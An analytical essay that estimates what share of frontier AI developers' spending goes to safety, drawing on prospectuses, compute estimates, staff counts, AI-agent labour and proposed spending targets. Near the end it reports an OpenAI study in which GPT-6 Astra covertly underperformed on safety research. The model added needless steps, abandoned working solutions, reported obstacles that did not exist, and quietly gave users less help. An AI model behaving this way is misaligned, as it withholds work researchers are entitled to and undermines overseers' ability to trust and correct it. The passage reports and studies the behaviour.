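Anthropic is the easiest frontier developer to study because its stock-market prospectus gives its revenue and operating loss, which add up to its total running costs. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reports the figures for 2024 and 2025. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) takes those for 2026 from the amended prospectus of 2 November.

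| Period | Revenue, $ billion | Operating loss, $ billion | Running costs, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.39 | 2.98 | 3.37 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | 8.06 | 12.65 |
| January–June 2026 | 16.29 | 0.69 | 16.98 |
| July–September 2026 | 16.96 | 0.57 | 17.52 |

Anthropic's running costs were higher in the third quarter of 2026 than in the first half of the year. Over half the money went on compute and infrastructure, which covers cloud fees, data-centre space, leased equipment and energy. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half, or 53% of running costs. Epoch AI estimated in November that this spending was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, about 57% of running costs, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

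Epoch AI estimates that compute spending grows about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If an Anthropic safety team's compute budget doubled every year, its share of the total would halve every year.

The third-quarter total needs adjusting before it is used to calculate the share spent on safety. It includes $5.0 billion for compute under short-term contracts, which costs Anthropic much more than the same capacity under long-term ones. It also includes $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. Without those charges, running costs were about $15.5 billion. Safety spending that consisted mostly of salaries would have been a smaller share of the total that quarter because compute was expensive.

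Anthropic's net loss can't be used as a total for its spending, because most of the loss was not money it spent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times, 2026) attributes $72.4 billion of that to a rise in the value of loans that investors can swap for shares and of similar instruments.

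The best figures for OpenAI are second-hand. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes an audited statement for 2025 that the reporter Ed Zitron made public and the Financial Times verified. The statement shows revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, about 2.7 times Anthropic's costs that year. Close to half of OpenAI's costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of computing power.

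### Research compute and inference

An estimator who wants to compare safety research with capabilities research has to take inference for customers out of these totals.

Epoch AI split Anthropic's 2025 spending into research compute, inference, and staff and other costs, using press reports from before the prospectus. Anthropic had reportedly spent $4.1 billion on training its models, which Epoch AI treated as research compute. Its reported gross margin was 40%, so inference for customers took 60% of its $4.5 billion in revenue, or $2.7 billion. Staff and everything else made up the remaining $2.9 billion of an estimated $9.7 billion total.

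Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and published much more detailed accounts.

| Share of total costs | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Inference | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | – | 27% | 15% |

The prospectus shows that the Anthropic column is only roughly right. Epoch AI's revenue figure was close, but Anthropic's actual running costs were $12.65 billion, about $3 billion more than Epoch AI's total. Epoch AI calculated its total from a reported loss that left out depreciation and some other costs, so the two totals aren't quite comparable. If the $4.1 billion figure for research compute is correct, it was 32% of actual running costs, not 42%.

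Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that 9.6% of this, or about $480 million, went to final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

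Safety's share of spending depends on which total it is compared with. If OpenAI had spent $100 million on compute for safety experiments in 2024, that would have been 21% of the cost of its final training runs but 2% of its spending on research compute. Headlines about the cost of training a famous model usually refer to the cost of final training runs, the smaller total.

Denain and Wu checked whether OpenAI was unusual by estimating the same share for MiniMax and Z.ai. They took research compute from the companies' accounts and worked out the cost of each final run from the number of calculations it needed. They divided that number by the calculations a chip completes in an hour in practice, then multiplied by an hourly rent of $1.50 to $3. Chips in a large training run reach perhaps 15 to 35% of their theoretical speed. On the chips they assumed, a run of 10²⁵ calculations would cost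 about $12 million at 35% of theoretical speed and $1.50 an hour, and about $56 million at 15% and $3 an hour.

Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research compute at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The pattern of final runs taking a minority of research compute seems to hold, but the evidence covers only three companies, and both Chinese firms spend far less than OpenAI.

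Denain and Wu also warn that they measured spending on compute, not the number of calculations performed. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a long training run, because jobs fail or wait for one another. Most safety compute probably goes to experiments, so safety's share of a company's calculations may be lower than its share of compute spending.

OpenAI's research compute has grown since 2024. The company reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Research and inference each used roughly half of OpenAI's compute that year, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). These figures imply that about $8 billion went to research. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and research would get about $25 billion at the same split.

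### No line for safety

Anthropic's main costs don't include a separate line for safety. Safety researchers' pay and experiments presumably fall under research and development, and the filters that check customers' requests presumably count as a cost of serving customers. Safety spending under the wide definition would then be spread over at least two lines, and an outsider couldn't separate it from the other spending in either.

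Some safety costs don't appear in company accounts. Anthropic says in the prospectus that it delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. A delay like this can lose a company a lot of sales, but accountants don't record sales that never happened. The chips Anthropic had already rented cost the same whether they trained that model or did something else.

Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, count 94 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page prospectus. These include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to the cover, Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and has to balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, but this duty does not set a minimum budget for safety.

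Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to accept real costs for safety (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). If he is right, this reflects the readers Anthropic had in mind more than its budget. A company selling shares has to warn investors about risks, but it has little reason to advertise expenses that bring in no revenue.

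No law or code of practice appears to require frontier developers to disclose what they spend on safety. American accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development costs, but not what the research was for. California's frontier AI law covers published safety plans and incident reports. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer, because companies that sign it agree to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing power, but it doesn't set an amount. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies but doesn't report their safety budgets.

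When they listed in Hong Kong, MiniMax and Z.ai reported research compute separately from inference and staff, which neither OpenAI nor Google does. This suggests that there is no technical obstacle to AI companies breaking down their spending. A regulator could ask for a safety figure in the same way, although it would first have to define safety.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta publish accounts every quarter, but each company's AI developer is too small a part of the business for its spending to stand out. The problem is clearest with compute. Google owned about 5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute. About half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies but also runs Google DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Google DeepMind shares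 the other half with products unrelated to frontier AI, so neither half matches the compute used for Google DeepMind's work.

Epoch AI first guessed that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's compute. Its later central estimate is 1.58 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Such ranges come from models that combine several uncertain inputs, some of which are guesses, as Epoch AI acknowledges in *AI Chip Users* (2026).

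Meta's spending on frontier AI is even harder to estimate because many of its chips run recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements that people see on Instagram. These systems are large models of the same basic type as chatbots, so an improvement to one can carry over to the other. Outside analysts estimated that Meta split its chips about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI in mid-2025, but Meta then gave frontier AI much higher priority and began renting chips from other companies.

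Spending on safety research is even harder to see in company accounts than spending on compute. Alphabet planned $75 billion of capital spending in 2025. If Google DeepMind had a safety budget of $300 million and doubled it, the increase would equal 0.4% of that capital spending, too little for a reader of Alphabet's accounts to notice.

Companies' spending is also hard to add together because they rent chips to one another. SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, has agreed to rent one of its largest data centres to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. SpaceX's chip purchases are capital spending and Anthropic's rent is a running cost, so adding SpaceX's capital spending to Anthropic's running costs counts the same chips twice.

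### Safety funding from outside the companies

Philanthropists, governments and universities also pay for safety research. None of that money is company spending, but it gives a sense of scale. *Safety Spending at Scale*, a page of an unofficial wiki on AI risk, gives these estimates for 2025:

| Source of money | Estimated spending, $ million |
|---|---|
| Frontier developers' own safety work | 400–700 |
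| Philanthropic funders | 150–250 |
| Governments | 100–200 |
| Universities | 50–100 |
| Total | 700–1,250 |

The three outside sources total $300–550 million. Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every three to five days in the third quarter of 2026. Its charges for matching donations that quarter were four to seven times the outside total, though they were not cash payments, and some of the donations may be unrelated to AI.

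These estimates are rough. The government figure covers technical standards and military work as well as evaluations, and the university figure covers fairness, so the outside total includes more than catastrophic-risk research. The wiki page also puts the pay of everyone who works full-time on AI safety at $550 million to $1.3 billion. That is nearly the same as the range for all safety spending, which would leave almost nothing for computing power, so the two ranges can't both have come from real budgets.

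### Where the circulating ratios come from

Several figures for safety's share of spending circulate with little explanation. Most of those below come from one wiki, whose page *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* gives a share for each of three companies.

| Claim | Safety spending | What it is divided by | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 5–8% | $400–700 million | Operating costs of $7–10 billion | The author's estimate from Anthropic's public statements about its safety team |
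| OpenAI, 1–3% | $200–400 million | Operating costs of about $14 billion | Estimate |
| Google DeepMind, 3–5% | $300–600 million | An assumed budget of $8–12 billion | Estimate |
| Worldwide, 1 to 100 or 150 | $700 million–1.25 billion | "Over $100 billion" of capabilities investment | Team sizes, company reports and grant databases |

The comparison of Anthropic's 5–8% with its rivals' lower shares rests on almost no evidence. Its only supporting footnote reads "Author estimates based on Anthropic public statements about safety team size and focus". The page lists safety spending as undisclosed at all three companies and labels its figures approximate. It also puts safety in a separate category from staff and compute, but does not specify which category includes safety researchers' salaries.

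The totals do not match the accounts published since then. Anthropic's running costs in 2025 were $12.65 billion, so $400–700 million would have been 3.2–5.5% of them. OpenAI's costs were $34 billion, well over twice the page's figure, so $200–400 million would have been 0.6–1.2%. Anthropic's share is still much higher, but only if the dollar amounts are right, and they are no better supported than the percentages. The page also divides safety spending by annualised revenue, which is a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. For Anthropic it uses $9 billion, but the company's revenue for the year was about half that.

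Anthropic's own figure of 6% falls inside the 5–8% range, but this is probably a coincidence, because the 6% is for one week's research compute and the range is a guess about all operating costs in 2025. The match makes the range look better supported than it is.

The ratio of 1 to 100 or 150 is a different kind of comparison because its safety figure includes spending by philanthropists, governments and universities, and its figure for capabilities investment is a round number with no breakdown. Dividing $100 billion for capabilities by safety spending of $1.25 billion and $700 million gives 80 and 143, so the published range is a little high at both ends. A short summary of the same page elsewhere on the wiki gives a ratio of 100 to 600.

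The two wiki pages also give different figures for company spending. *Safety Spending at Scale* puts safety spending by all frontier developers together at $400–700 million, the same range that *Frontier Lab Cost Structure* gives for Anthropic alone. The second page's figures for the three companies add up to $900 million–1.7 billion. Using that sum in the worldwide total would change the ratio to between 1 to 44 and 1 to 83.

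The $100 billion is the less reliable of the two figures in the ratio. OpenAI and Anthropic together had running costs of about $47 billion in 2025, including the cost of serving customers. The total reaches $100 billion only if it includes other companies or capital spending on data centres, and much of the data centre capacity isn't used for research. Using the wiki's safety figure for OpenAI, the ratio of safety spending to all of the company's costs is between 1 to 85 and 1 to 170, while the ratio to its research compute of about $8 billion is between 1 to 20 and 1 to 40.

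Another page of the wiki puts the ratio of safety to capabilities spending at 1 to 10,000. If capabilities spending is $100 billion a year, that implies $10 million for safety. Split among the 85 technical safety researchers McAleese counted at three companies, this is about $118,000 each, with nothing left for compute or anyone else in the field. The ratio is almost certainly wrong by a factor of ten or more as an estimate of what companies spend on safety. It could be right only for something much narrower, such as one type of funder's spending compared with the whole industry's.

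People can also repeat a guess without saying it is one. *Safety Spending at Scale* states that Anthropic "already" allocates 5–8% to safety, and offers this as an example other companies might follow. The words "author estimates" appear only on the other page.

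## Putting the estimates on one scale

If an outsider knows what shares of a developer's research payroll and research compute go to safety, they can estimate the safety share of its research budget without a guess like the wiki's 5–8%. The two shares can be combined because pay and compute make up most of a research budget. Frontier developers usually spend more on compute than on people, so the compute share needs more weight.

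### A staff share and a compute share

Call compute's part of research spending k, so that pay takes the remaining 1 − k. If safety gets a fraction h of the payroll and a fraction c of the compute, its share of the research budget is:

(1 − k)h + kc

A hypothetical developer spends $1 billion a year on research, $850 million of it on compute, so k is 0.85. Safety staff earn 5% of the payroll, or $7.5 million, and use 1.5% of the compute, or $12.75 million. Safety spending totals $20.25 million, or 2.0% of the budget. The company then raises safety's share of compute to 10% without hiring anyone. Safety now gets $85 million of compute and $92.5 million in all, or 9.25% of the budget. An outsider counting staff would find 5% both times, although the safety budget had more than quadrupled.

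Doubling the safety staff would raise safety's share of spending much less. With 10% of the payroll and 1.5% of the compute, safety's share is 2.8%. When compute makes up most of a company's spending, the number of safety staff is poor evidence of how much the company spends on safety.

The h in the formula is also a share of pay rather than headcount. If safety researchers are 5% of the staff and earn one and a half times as much as their colleagues, they receive 7.3% of total pay. No frontier developer is known to publish pay by team, so an estimator has to use the share of headcount and accept the resulting error.

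The formula is a weighted average, so the answer lies between h and c. If h is 4% and c is 6%, safety's share is between 4% and 6% whatever k is. k matters much only when h and c are far apart.

### Compute's part of research spending

The 0.85 in the example is invented, and the accounts published so far suggest a lower figure. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, 58% of its operating expenses. The share was 53% in the first half of 2026. But these are shares of everything the company spends, including the cost of serving customers and selling to them.

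The Tom's Hardware breakdown allows a closer estimate of k for research alone. Anthropic's running costs in the first half of 2026 were $16.98 billion, including $2.38 billion for serving customers and about $3.1 billion for partner fees and marketing. That leaves about $11.5 billion for research and administration. At least $5.93 billion of this was compute for training, research and internal use of Claude, so k is at least 0.52. Excluding administration would raise k further. If administration cost $1.5 billion, for example, k would be at least 0.59.

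The values are higher for the two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong. Dividing research compute by the sum of research compute and staff costs gives 0.75 for MiniMax and 0.72 for Z.ai. Both are probably a little low, since the staff costs include people who don't do research. These firms are also far smaller. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million.

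The table keeps the example's figures for safety and changes only k.

| k | 5% of payroll, 1.5% of compute | 10% of payroll, 1.5% of compute | 5% of payroll, 10% of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 3.2% | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| 0.60 | 2.9% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| 0.75 | 2.4% | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| 0.85 | 2.0% | 2.8% | 9.25% |

When k is 0.85, an extra percentage point of the compute adds almost six times as much to the safety budget as an extra point of the payroll. When k is 0.60, it adds only one and a half times as much. So if 0.60 is about right for Anthropic, we can still learn a fair amount about its safety spending from head count. We could learn less at a company that spent more on chips per researcher.

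### The evidence about Anthropic

Anthropic is the only frontier developer for which there is at least some evidence of every kind. Turning its safety head counts into shares of staff requires its total head count, which changed fast. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* gives a figure of 3,000 employees in late 2025. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $6.6 million per employee over the latest 12 months. Revenue for the year to September 2026 was about $35 billion, so the company had about 5,300 employees, either on average over that year or at the end of it.

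| Evidence | What it measures | Value | Date | Divided by | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of researchers (McAleese) | Technical safety researchers | 40 FTEs, about 1.3% | September 2025 | 3,000 employees | Too low |
| Search of public profiles (Glass.ai, in Olson) | Staff doing any safety-related work | 119 people, 2.2–4.0% | March 2026 | 3,000–5,300 employees | Too low for the wide definition, unclear for the narrow one |
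| Company statement on staff | Engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy | About 150 people | From April 2026 | No total given | Far too high for the narrow definition |
| Company statement on compute | Compute for work that mainly advances safety | About 6% | 13–20 July 2026 | Research compute | Too low if much work serves two purposes, too high if Anthropic sorted generously |
| Titles of publications (*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*) | Posts that appear to be about safety | Falling, no percentage given | 2021–2025 | 86 posts on the main blog | Too low without the alignment blog, too high if the company withholds capabilities work |
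| Accounts (Tom's Hardware) | Compute for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion, no safety figure | January–June 2026 | – | Not usable for safety alone |
| Guess on a wiki | All safety spending | 5–8% | 2025 | Assumed operating costs of $7–10 billion | Unknown, but 3.2–5.5% of the actual costs |

Most of the disagreement disappears once the estimates use the same definitions and totals. McAleese's count is a third of Glass.ai's mainly because his definition of safety work was much narrower. The Glass.ai share changes by nearly a factor of two depending on whether the total comes from late 2025 or the following year. The 150 engineers moved only temporarily, so they can't be added to the 119.

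The publication row can't go on the same scale. The study describes it as an accurate measurement of something whose connection to the study's question is doubtful, and a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post thought that only private data could settle the question.

Only two rows, the Glass.ai count and the compute figure, can go into the formula. With 4% for h, 6% for c and 0.60 for k, safety gets 5.2% of Anthropic's research spending. Compute is the larger part in dollars. If the week in July was typical, Anthropic spent about $360 million on safety compute in six months, which is 6% of $5.93 billion. The 5.2% combines Glass.ai's broad definition of safety staff with Anthropic's own classification of its compute, so it is closer to the wide definition than the narrow one. The narrow share must be lower, because both inputs include some work that customers pay for. How much lower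 depends mainly on what Anthropic counted in the 6%.

### Changing the total and the count

Glass.ai divided its count by all employees, including salespeople and recruiters, whose jobs a safety researcher would not otherwise be doing. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* summarises a report by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic. In that report, technical employees made up 56% of the company's staff, down from 61% a year earlier. Anthropic was still hiring technical people, but more slowly than people in sales, finance and recruitment.

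If safety staff stayed at 7% of technical employees all year, their share of all employees would fall from 4.3% to 3.9%.

The next table applies Anthropic's 56% share of technical staff to all four companies that Glass.ai covered. This is a rough assumption, since nobody has published the same figure for the others. Because technical staff also include engineers who build products, the last row uses a guess that a quarter of all employees are researchers. The right-hand column shows the results if Glass.ai found only half the safety staff.

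| Total | 373 safety staff | 746 safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 employees | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 6,160 technical staff | 6.1% | 12.1% |
| 2,750 researchers | 13.6% | 27.1% |

The same search of the same profiles can therefore produce estimates from 3.4% to 27.1%. The bottom row is too high, because many of the 373 work on policy, security or user protection and are not researchers. If half are not researchers, the 13.6% falls back to 6.8%. An estimate that limits the total to researchers has to limit the safety count in the same way, but public profiles rarely contain enough detail to do that.

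Safety's estimated share of the budget varies less than its share of staff. For Anthropic alone, the lowest reasonable staff share is 119 out of 5,300 employees, or 2.2%. The highest is 14.2%, which comes from doubling the count and dividing by 56% of 3,000 employees. If safety research gets 6% of compute and k is 0.60, the budget share is between 4.5% and 9.3% across that range of staff shares. If k is 0.85, it is between 5.4% and 7.2%.

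The compute share matters at least as much. With the staff share at 4% and k at 0.60, raising c from 3% to 11% raises the budget share from 3.4% to 8.2%. The low value of c would apply if a stricter definition excluded half of Anthropic's safety compute, and the high value would apply if the company had counted half of a large body of shared work as safety. Better staff data would narrow the estimate, but for a company with Anthropic's costs, two more weeks of compute data, sorted by a published rule, would help about as much and should be easier for the company to release.

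### AI agents as uncounted labour

These estimates assume that people do the research. At the frontier developers, AI agents now do some of it, and headcounts based on LinkedIn profiles miss that work.

About 30,000 agents were working inside Anthropic at any one time in August, and Scripps News reports that 90% of the company's research and development involved Claude. Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from effectively zero in February. By Anthropic's definition, Claude leads a task when it takes it from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves the work.

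OpenAI measured labour directly. According to The Next Web, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, counting eight hours as a day. Before June, the ratio was below one. Financial Express reports a ratio of about six to one across Anthropic in August and 19 to one in its research groups.

Anthropic's figures don't quite match. If 5,300 employees each work eight hours a day and use six agent-hours for each hour they work, they would keep about 10,600 agents running around the clock, roughly a third of the 30,000. The six-to-one ratio covers agents that employees direct, and the 30,000 may include others that start automatically. Comparisons between the two companies are even less reliable, because an agent-hour can include waiting time. In Anthropic employees' interactive sessions with Claude, about 80% of the time is spent waiting for the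 person to respond.

An agent's day is also worth less than a researcher's. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning was a tiny part of what agents produced. Still, there are enough agents to far outnumber the people in a head count. If Anthropic's 30,000 agents were split between safety and other work in the same proportion as its research compute in July, 6% of them, or 1,800, would work on safety. That is about 15 for each of the 119 people Glass.ai found.

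Head counts can misstate the share of labour because they count each researcher as one person, and some researchers use agents far more than others. At OpenAI, the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, over ten times as much as the median researcher.

Suppose a developer has 50 safety researchers and 950 capabilities researchers, and that an agent-day equals a person-day of labour. If everyone uses 3.1 agent-days per workday, safety has 5% of the labour. If safety researchers use only one each while capabilities researchers still use 3.1, safety's share falls to 2.5%. If safety researchers instead use 19 each, it rises to 20%. Safety's share of staff is 5% in all three cases.

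Headcounts are also hard to compare over time. McAleese estimated that Anthropic had 15 technical safety researchers in 2022 and 40 in 2025, but the later group had much better tools. Mint reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the average Anthropic engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day as in 2024, and that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions in September. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and the Anthropic Institute cautions that more output does not necessarily mean better code or more effect on the business. Even so, a safety or capabilities team that stayed the same size from 2025 to 2026 could have done much more work in the second year.

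Agents also shift spending from staff to compute. The more work the company gives them, the higher k becomes and the less useful a staff share is for estimating the budget.

### Whether agents help safety research as much

If agents speed up safety and capabilities research equally, the ratio of spending on the two still matches the ratio of research effort. If agents help capabilities more, safety's share of the research effort is smaller than its share of the budget.

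The most encouraging result comes from an Anthropic experiment in which copies of Claude worked as automated alignment researchers, studying how to train a strong model using a weaker one as its supervisor. The agents scored 0.97 on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its supervisor and 1 means it does as well as it would with correct training answers. However, according to gentic.news, Anthropic said the problem was "unusually well-suited for automation". Progress on it is measured by a single number, which an agent can raise by trying one idea after another, while most alignment problems are harder to define, let alone score. The agents were optimising that number in a simplified setting, so their high score is limited evidence that their methods would work when a company trains a real product. The experiment shows that agents can do some safety research very well,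 but it did not compare them with agents doing capabilities research.

If Anthropic's disputed 12% figure is the share of compute for AI-driven research that goes to safety, safety researchers there use agents at least as heavily as their colleagues. The figure doesn't show how well the agents perform.

In a report published on 4 November 2026, OpenAI made a direct comparison in which safety fared worse. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the fullest account of the report. In August, OpenAI researchers had noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading model, added needless preliminary steps to alignment work, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no headway for several days on an evaluation of sabotage by AI models, then switched to another model and progressed quickly.

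To test this, OpenAI built pairs of coding tasks that differed only in variable names, function names, comments and documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like capabilities research. OpenAI used a hidden checklist to measure how much of the work the model finished. Astra completed about 10% of the items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference.

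OpenAI then removed runs step by step to find where the gap came from:

| Runs included | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All | 6 |
| Without open refusals | 5 |
| Also without runs where the model's reasoning stated an intention to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also without runs where its reasoning contained any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

So the shortfall was concentrated in runs where Astra had misgivings about the task, though it rarely wrote down a decision to do less. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (2026) quotes Marcus Williams's explanation that the model probably found the tasks "sketchy" but did not want to refuse openly. Safety research often does look suspicious, since it includes work like training a model to evade a monitor as a way to test the monitor. Telling the model to be careful, as a safety researcher might well do,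 widened the gap by half.

Mowshowitz finds the result alarming whatever the model's motive, because a model that quietly does worse on safety research could help pass its flaws on to its successors. OpenAI searched the model's reasoning at scale and found no evidence that it was hiding its abilities or deliberately obstructing safety research, but could not rule out motives that did not appear in the reasoning. The size of the effect matters more than the motive for the question of spending.

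In OpenAI's records of everyday use, Astra explicitly decided to give less help without telling the user in 0.25% of safety and alignment tasks, compared with 0.11% of ordinary capabilities tasks. The 0.25% figure is probably a large undercount, because the test suggests that most of the lost work leaves no explicit statement of such a decision, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag most of the bad sessions.

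If the gap in the test carried over to all research, a developer that gave safety 6% of its agents' work would get 3.8% of the useful output from it. That is a pessimistic reading of one coding evaluation, and researchers who notice the problem can switch to a weaker model. The problem may also be fixable. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning, and it disappeared when researchers subtracted the changes made by one set of training examples from the finished model, although OpenAI could not establish that those examples caused it. The company says it is building new tests and monitors for this behaviour and will change how it trains later models.

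## Proposed spending targets and comparisons with other fields

Even under a fairly broad definition of safety, Anthropic seems to spend about 5% of its research budget on it. Most people who have proposed a target for AI companies ask for between 20% and 50%. Few explain why they chose their number.

### A third of research budgets

The best-known target comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which calls on large technology companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research and development budgets into safety and ethical use. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI, wrote the paper with 23 other researchers. It came out in draft a week before the first international AI Safety Summit (Reuters, *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers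 say*, 2023) and in the journal *Science* in May 2024.

Bengio and colleagues argue for spending more because they think that problems such as overseeing systems more capable than people are unlikely to disappear as models grow, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They also cite estimates that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. The only reason they give for choosing a third is "given the stakes", and their other arguments for a large increase would support a fifth or a half just as well.

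The paper adds that a third of the budget would be comparable to what companies spend on capabilities. That is true only if another third goes to something else. If all the rest goes to capabilities, safety gets half as much. According to The Logic's *Bengio, Hinton and others call for more enforcement spending on AI safety*, Bengio and Hinton previously argued for a ratio as high as one to one. The one-third figure may be a compromise among the 25 authors, though the paper doesn't describe how they chose it.

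The target uses the wide definition of safety research, which includes reducing bias and making models robust as well as detecting dangerous capabilities and keeping control of autonomous systems. This makes the target much easier to meet. A hypothetical company that spends 6% of its research budget on catastrophic risk and 15% on bias, reliability and training with human feedback would need another 12 percentage points to reach a third under the wide definition, and 27 under the narrow one.

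If compute made up 60% of Anthropic's research budget in the first half of 2026, that budget was about $9.9 billion. A third of it would have been $3.3 billion in six months, compared with about $0.5 billion at the 5.2% estimated earlier.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposed the same figure that month. In the statement from the first meeting, published in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the signatories ask leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development to safety. They also ask governments to fund academic and non-profit work on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion". Six of the 19 signatories also wrote the paper with Bengio and Hinton, so the two calls are hardly independent.

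The statement's definition falls between the narrow and wide ones. It calls for systems that people can control and that resist malicious users, but also for systems that withstand rare failures, a quality customers would pay for. It doesn't explain the one-third share either. The same group, IDAIS, issued the *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* in September 2024. ETO's summary of it lists emergency preparedness, independent audits and research on verifying safety claims, but no spending share.

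### Shares of computing power

In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton said companies should spend 20 to 30% of their computing resources on studying how AI might escape human control, which fits the narrow definition (BNN Bloomberg, *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says*, 2024). He argued that researchers should run many experiments while AI is still slightly less intelligent than people and people have a chance of staying in control. This explains why the work needs compute and shouldn't wait, but the range itself appears to be a judgement.

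Hinton's target is more demanding than it looks, because he seems to mean 20–30% of all of a company's compute. A company that uses half its compute for research would have to give safety 40–60% of that half, unless it took some from serving customers. Anthropic, which gives safety 3–6% of all its compute, would have to raise that share three- to tenfold, or more if some of that work falls outside Hinton's definition. OpenAI's 20% pledge matches the bottom of his range only on the most generous reading.

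The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, went further in August 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that American law should require developers to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. The plan is meant to slow the development of dangerous systems, so the split reflects the group's preferred limit on capabilities research more than an estimate of how much safety research is needed.

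The AI Futures Project would start the minimum share of compute for safety at around 5%. This is the only number in any of these proposals that comes with a specific reason, which is that it is low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent all of it on capabilities. Regulators would adjust the rules until the compute produced safety results without much capabilities progress, and only then raise the minimum to something like 25%. The 25% is an example, though the group did model how its limits would affect the speed of AI progress, assuming that the 25% for safety would advance capabilities as much as an extra 5% of compute spent on them directly.

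It would address the labelling problem by requiring companies to publish the work. A regulator would not have to decide whether an experiment counted as safety research, because a company that did capabilities research with this compute would pay the full cost and share the benefit with every competitor. Companies could also donate the compute to safety non-profits.

Companies may keep their best code out of any experiment they have to publish, which would make the safety research less relevant to their real systems. The AI Futures Project would let outside auditors approve exceptions, such as code that reveals how a model is built. It also considers a version without publication, in which auditors check that the work is about safety and estimate how much it helps the company's own models. Auditors would then again have difficulty telling the two kinds of research apart, though they would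 have better access than any outsider has now.

| Proposal | Minimum for safety | Divided by | Definition | How the number was reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 | A third | AI research and development budget | Wide | Chosen |
| International Dialogues (Center for Human-Compatible AI), 2023 | A third | AI research and development | Between narrow and wide | Chosen |
| Hinton (BNN Bloomberg), 2024 | 20–30% | Computing resources | Narrow | Chosen |
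| AI Futures Project, 2026 | 5% at first, later perhaps 25% | All compute | Safety research that the company publishes | A reason for the 5%, a guess for the 25% |

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* gives 5% to safety in its model of a developer at full speed. That figure doesn't belong in this table because it is a starting assumption, and the paper doesn't present it as a target or a measurement.

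### Legislation

A California bill, State Senator Josh Becker's Frontier AI Safety Act, would require major developers to devote a percentage of their research to safety, report the investment publicly and have it independently verified, according to KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026). KALW doesn't give the percentage. The reporting rule might matter more than the minimum, since it would produce independently verified figures, which no frontier developer publishes today.

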